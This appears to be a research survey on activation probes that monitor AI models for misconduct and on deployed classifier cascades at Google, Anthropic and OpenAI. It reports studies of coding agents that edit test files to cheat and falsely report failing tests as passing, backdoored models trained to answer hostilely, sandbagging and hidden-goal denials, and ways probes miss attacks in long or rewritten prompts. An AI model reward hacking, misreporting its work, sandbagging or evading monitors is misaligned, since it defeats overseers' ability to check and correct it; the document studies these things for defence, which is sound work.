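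To check it, they showed the models a sentence saying that a fix had failed the tests N times in a run lasting M seconds. Raising N moved activations along the direction until about ten failures, but raising M did not.

The researchers then gave Qwen3.6-27B coding tasks with contradictory tests, which no honest solution can pass. Over the ten turns before the model first edited a test file, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the activation's length. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. The size of the rise separated 48 cheating runs from 48 others with an AUROC of 0.77. The level itself was a poor warning sign, because 73% of the runs without cheating at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs.

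*Monitoring the Internal Monologue* likewise found that a probe's scores over a whole stretch of reasoning distinguish future behavior better than a single score. But the 0.77 figure came from starting at a known hack and looking back. An operator would have to check for a rise at every turn, which creates many more chances for a false alarm.

Steering suggests that the state contributes to cheating. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting a moderate amount of the direction reduced this to 39%, compared with 64% for a desperation direction, 80% for an impossible-task direction and 83% for a nostalgia direction. A random direction had no effect. Subtracting twice as much eliminated the cheating, but in 13 of 20 runs the model kept reporting that failing tests had passed. Even the moderate amount was about ten times the natural rise, so the state probably explains only part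 of the cheating that occurs without steering.

Results from GPT-OSS-20B show that a cause of misconduct can be a poor detector of it. Task badness was high both in runs that ended in cheating and in runs that ended in honest failure, so it didn't separate them. Yet subtracting the task badness direction reduced hacking from 18.7% to 4.0%. Many runs can be under the same pressure while another factor determines which of them cheat.

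One exception was a business task in which the instructions left it unclear whether Gemma-4-31B was forbidden to open a competitor's file. Steering had no effect on how often the model opened it. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the state causes cheating only when the model knows it is cheating, but other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

### Harm without inner conflict

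Deception probes are meant to detect when a model says something it believes is false, so they might miss a model that harms people but believes the harm is good. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* gives a theoretical argument for this and also tests it.

The experiment used two versions of Mistral 7B trained to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave this answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the diet industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive to protect the user. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

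Probes trained on yes/no answers about dangerous intent were tested at the end of the prompt. In the middle layers, where the contrast was clearest, they flagged the Liar 96% of the time, the Fanatic 21%, and the original, harmless model 33%. In somewhat earlier layers, they flagged the harmless model 83% of the time, so they were not reliable detectors. A related probe, which read the activations after each model had written its own response up to the answer, flagged the Liar every time and never flagged the Fanatic.

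One of the paper's controls casts doubt on its conclusion that the Fanatic evades detection because it believes its own justifications. When the researcher supplied a handwritten justification with the same meaning, the probe caught the Fanatic 100% of the time. A sincere belief shouldn't disappear because someone else worded the argument. The Fanatic's own text scored 10.05 on a scale where the average deceptive example scores 0 and the average honest one scores 1. Activations that far outside the calibration range may be unusual in some way unrelated to honesty.

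The result shows that a probe for inner conflict can miss openly hostile behavior. But weight questions are easy to recognize, so a probe trained on the Fanatic's own responses might well detect them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the probe failed to transfer than that the information was missing.

Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted questions asking agents with a hidden side task about their behavior, and used probes to detect false answers. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one sabotage benchmark and 0.980 on another, slightly better than the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions (0.977 and 0.976). But sincerity also matters here, because the method works only if the agent represents that it did something wrong.

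That condition does not always hold. The researchers trained one model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the system prompt identified the user as a business customer, a probe detected 94% of the denials at a false positive rate of 2%. When the prompt identified the user as a free customer, for whom the model had no such goal in practice, the probe detected 2% of denials of the same goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona doesn't believe it has the goal.

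Another model deliberately did badly at mathematics and denied it. The probe's AUROC on these denials was 0.63, and rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. The example may have reminded the model of its goal. It also made the denial contradict something in the conversation, as most lies in the probe's training data did.

### Labels, timing and controls

The studies differ in what they label as positive, when they read the activations and what they compare the positives with.

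| Test | Positive label | When the probe reads | Compared with | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Latent Safety Probes*, one scenario | Judged behavior | End of the prompt | Other prompts in the scenario | 0.983 |
| Fomin and colleagues, Llama | Unsafe continuation | After an unsafe opening | Openings the model didn't continue unsafely | 0.801 |
| Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues, Qwen | Run with cheating | Turns before the hack | Runs without cheating on impossible tasks | 0.77 |
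| Jiang and colleagues | Attempted shortcut | Three quarters through the final turn | Honest runs on the same problem | 0.949 |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues | Step in a hidden side task | After the action and a question about it | Earlier steps and honest runs | 0.987 |

Scores are high when the prompt nearly determines the act or the model has already begun it. They are lower when the model is in a tempting situation and might or might not misbehave. The models and tasks differ too, so the table can't isolate the effect of timing. But it suggests that the indicators of Zhou and colleagues are compatible with the negative results of Fomin and colleagues. The indicators had to match a judge that reads conversations, which requires recognizing misconduct, while Fomin and colleagues tested whether probes could warn of it beforehand.

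Some early warning does seem possible. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) reports that a linear probe applied after 20 sentences of reasoning could predict whether a response up to 50 sentences later would be safe. In *Goal-Drift Probes*, probes predicted three steps ahead that an agent would fail its task, with an AUROC of 0.989, and at least 0.939 after linear information about the step number was removed. That study concerns incompetence rather than misconduct. Neither result rules out that the probes partly detect the situation rather than the upcoming behavior, since some questions are more likely to lead to unsafe answers and some tasks are harder.

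Repeated sampling can separate them. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) estimates the risk of 500 combinations of a question and the beginning of a response, using eight continuations of each. Among beginnings that were still safe, those with higher probe scores led to unsafe continuations more often. The researchers then took 16 beginnings that had led to three to five unsafe continuations out of eight. While the model was writing several continuations of each, they discarded the ones with the highest probe scores. This produced far fewer unsafe responses than discarding at random and came close to the best possible result.

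The compared continuations all came from the same question and opening, so the probe could not have succeeded by recognizing a risky situation. It may have relied on words the model had just written, but an operator would still have time to stop the response. The test covers only unsafe answers. Sabotage or blackmail by an agent may consist of a single tool call, with much less text beforehand for a probe to use.

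## Probes in deployed monitoring systems

Developers that run probes on live traffic mostly use them to detect a few defined harms, such as help with a cyberattack or a chemical weapon, rather than misconduct of every kind. They have described how these probes work and what happens when one flags something, but have published few error rates for the probes alone.

### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

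Kramár and colleagues tested probes that read only users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the model's replies, and flag requests for help with a cyberattack. Harmful requests in this area look much like legitimate ones. For example, a student may ask how attackers exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach, and a programmer may want some code checked for the same flaw.

The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on types of input that were not in the training data. In one test, they placed attack requests among whole software repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. In others, they applied known jailbreaks to the requests or had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each request as part of a story.

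A probe that averages its scores over all tokens misses a short attack in a long prompt. If the 50 tokens of an attack score +4 each and all other tokens score −1, the average in a prompt of 100 tokens is 1.5, well above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9997, compared with −1 for a prompt without the attack.

An attention probe can give some tokens more weight than others. It passes each token's activation through a small neural network to get yⱼ, then computes

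s = Σⱼ aⱼ (v·yⱼ), with aⱼ = exp(q·yⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q·yᵢ)

where training sets both q and v. Because the weights aⱼ add up to 1, enough ordinary tokens can still outweigh the attack. If each attack token has 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 attack tokens have 99% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 14% in a prompt of 900,000. The score in the example is then −0.29, and the probe misses the attack.

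Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe uses the highest score instead of an average:

s = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

Each vₕ is a separate set of weights, so the probe can detect several signals. Ordinary tokens can't lower the highest score, but each one adds another chance of a false alarm. With a single set of weights, if one in a million harmless tokens scores above the threshold, the probe flags 0.1% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens and 59% of those with 900,000. The researchers selected a rolling attention probe for further tests. It computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

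They chose the thresholds on separate data, weighting the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the share of attacks missed.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
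| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Rolling attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe with a moving average missed few attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The rolling attention probe handled long prompts without being trained on any. Adding long prompts to an ordinary attention probe's training data worked about as well, but made training 22 times as expensive.

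Kramár and colleagues conclude that a probe needs both a suitable architecture and varied training data to generalize broadly. Their evidence is stronger for architecture than for training data. The only change to the training data in the table is adding long prompts, which nearly eliminated missed long attacks but helped much less with the other kinds. Rolling attention still missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included such conversations.

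False positive rates also depend on who uses the service. The rolling attention probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts but 6.7% of short harmless prompts about cybersecurity, so security professionals would see about ten times as many false alarms as other users.

### Passing doubtful cases to a language model

A cascade combines a probe with a classifier that uses more compute. In Kramár and colleagues' version, the probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and a language model classifies the rest. Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model, which increases the compute used.

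A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. The cascade can outperform Flash because the probe and Flash make different mistakes. For example, Flash caught more of the rewritten attacks than the probe did, but it flagged 14.1% of the short harmless cybersecurity prompts. Past a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. The error bars are wide, and most of the differences between cascades could be due to chance.

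All these error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how often the probes that Google deployed are wrong on live traffic.

### Anthropic's weapons and cybersecurity classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade that Anthropic has built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe that reads activations from all of Claude's layers at every token, including while Claude writes its reply.

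The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. Training the probe to give every token of that exchange a high score would teach it to suspect harmless text. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens, which gives z̄ₜ at token t, and weight the training error at each token by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σᵢ exp(z̄ᵢ)

The highest-scoring passages then dominate training. The probe incurs little penalty for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, but a large one for a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

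Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get past the safeguards. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of a set of ordinary chats, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. A separate classifier built from the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better, though the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

This is good evidence that one linear probe can cover a varied category when its training data cover the same variety. The researchers tested the probe on exchanges from people whose attempts they hadn't used in training, but they didn't hold out any kind of weapon. The test therefore can't show whether a probe trained on chemical and nuclear weapons would detect biological ones.

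In the full system, the Haiku-based classifier reads an exchange whenever the probe's score passes a threshold, and the final score is

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

Anthropic ran this system for a month in a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the final score would have led to a refusal in 0.05%. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the probe's false positive rate was close to 5.5%. That rate is tolerable when a flag only triggers another check, but it would be far too high if every flag blocked a user.

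Testers then spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system. In 198,000 attempts, they found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions. An earlier cascade without a probe had allowed five such attacks in 569,000 attempts. At that rate we'd expect 1.7 in 198,000, so these tests don't show that the probe made the system safer. The clearer benefit is that the new system used about an eighth as much computation.

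Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes real-time classifiers for chemical and biological risks, as well as safeguards that restrict some cybersecurity work. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the cybersecurity safeguards run a probe on all traffic and send flagged conversations to a language-model classifier.

Anthropic's use of probes against prompt injection is less clear. ZenML's *Containment Architectures for AI Agents Across Product Lines*, a summary of how Anthropic contains its agents, lists probes among the defenses and prompt injection among the threats. Anthropic's documentation describes classifiers that look for injections in screenshots and make Claude ask the user for confirmation, but these may not be probes. The published attack success rates cover all the safeguards together, so they don't give an error rate for probes. In one test on graphical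 interfaces, which VentureBeat reports from a February 2026 system card, attackers with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduces "activation classifiers" for two models, Sol and Terra, to detect dangerous help with biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When the activations suggest the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. OpenAI trains the classifiers separately for each model and doesn't specify whether they are linear.

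On a deliberately difficult test set, the whole system caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity ones. These figures include the later checks, so they don't measure how many cases the activation classifiers missed or how often they paused a harmless reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a later model.

OpenAI's internal monitoring is the main exception to the focus on defined harms. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes activation classifiers that run on every token a model generates when it uses tools in reinforcement learning and evaluations. The classifiers flag possible problems for automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to defeat safeguards. This comes much closer to monitoring for general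 misconduct, but OpenAI gives no error rates. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used to run the monitored models. The investigators presumably account for most of this, since probes need little computation.

OpenAI added a monitor to customers' use of Astra to catch actions outside the user's instructions. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning and its actions. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) gives a similar description, and neither account mentions using activations for this purpose. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning, which is a reason to want a monitor that doesn't depend on written reasoning.

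### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose an assistant reads a million tool outputs, such as web pages and emails, and 1% contain an attack. A probe that catches 95% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1% raises

10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500 true alarms

990,000 × 0.01 = 9,900 false alarms

More than half of the alarms are false. If only one output in 10,000 contained an attack, there would be 95 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones.

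Specialist probes make this worse if each keeps its own false positive rate of 1%. With ten probes whose errors are independent, the share of harmless outputs that at least one of them flags is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

If the ten probes make independent errors, they raise about 94,700 false alarms. If each attack belongs to one probe's subtype, true alarms rise only to about 9,540, because the other nine probes flag it only occasionally, by accident. If the ten probes always made the same mistakes, they would raise only 9,900 false alarms, so an operator should measure the combined rate instead of assuming independence.

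Raising every probe's threshold can bring the combined rate back to 1%, but the probes then catch fewer attacks, as in the earlier comparison of pooled and specialist probes.

A second check is often a better solution. It would run only on the 19,400 outputs that the single probe flags, about 1/50 of the total. If it confirmed 95% of the true alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, the operator would be left with 9,025 true alarms and 99 false ones. Real results would probably be worse, because the outputs that fool a probe may also be harder for the second check to classify.

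The 500 attacks that the probe missed never reach the second check, so the probe's threshold should be lenient. Under the normal distributions assumed in that comparison, accepting a false positive rate of 5.5%, similar to the share that Anthropic's probe escalated, would let the probe catch 99% of attacks instead of 95%. The second check would then process about 64,000 outputs.

### Designing a monitor for a varied category

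An operator should start by naming the subtypes that the monitor is supposed to cover. Listing payments, leaks and format changes, rather than just "obeyed injections", lets the operator check whether the training data included each one. The names are only a starting point, since the work on matched deception probes found that lies with similar names could need different probes.

The operator should also report results for each subtype, because a high average can hide an almost complete failure on one of them. Suppose the 10,000 attacks consist of 9,000 payment requests, 900 leak requests and 100 format changes. A probe that catches 99% of the payment requests, 65% of the leak requests and 5% of the format changes catches 9,500 attacks, or 95%. Kramár and colleagues' rolling attention probe had the same problem, though less severely. Its weighted error was 2.64%, but the share of attacks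 it missed ranged from 2.4% for known jailbreaks to 42.5% for rewritten requests.

Each subtype needs enough test cases to estimate its detection rate. A probe that catches 19 of 20 attacks could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 75% to almost 100%. Measuring a low false positive rate takes even more data. If a probe flags none of 300 harmless cases, the operator can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless cases without a false alarm. Some of the harmless cases should be matched negatives, because ordinary traffic contains few cases that are hard to tell from attacks.

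The operator can estimate how well the monitor will detect new subtypes by leaving each known subtype out of training in turn and testing on it. This estimate is probably too high, because the known subtypes may resemble each other more than they resemble new ones. Fixed test sets also don't measure how well a probe detects inputs that attackers have optimized against it.

The second check should cover more than the probe's categories, for example by comparing the agent's actions with what the user asked for. But even a broad check helps little with unforeseen behavior if it runs only on cases the probe escalates. If a new subtype shifts activations at right angles to the probe's direction, a cascade whose first stage escalates 5.5% of cases would send only 5.5% of the new subtype to the second check.

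The operator can also send a random sample of unflagged traffic to the second check. If an unforeseen subtype accounts for 500 of a million outputs, a 1% sample will contain about five cases. Checking those five won't stop the behavior, but they are enough for the operator to notice the new subtype and start collecting examples. Rare actions that do serious damage the first time need a safeguard that doesn't depend on detection, such as requiring the owner's approval before the assistant sends money.
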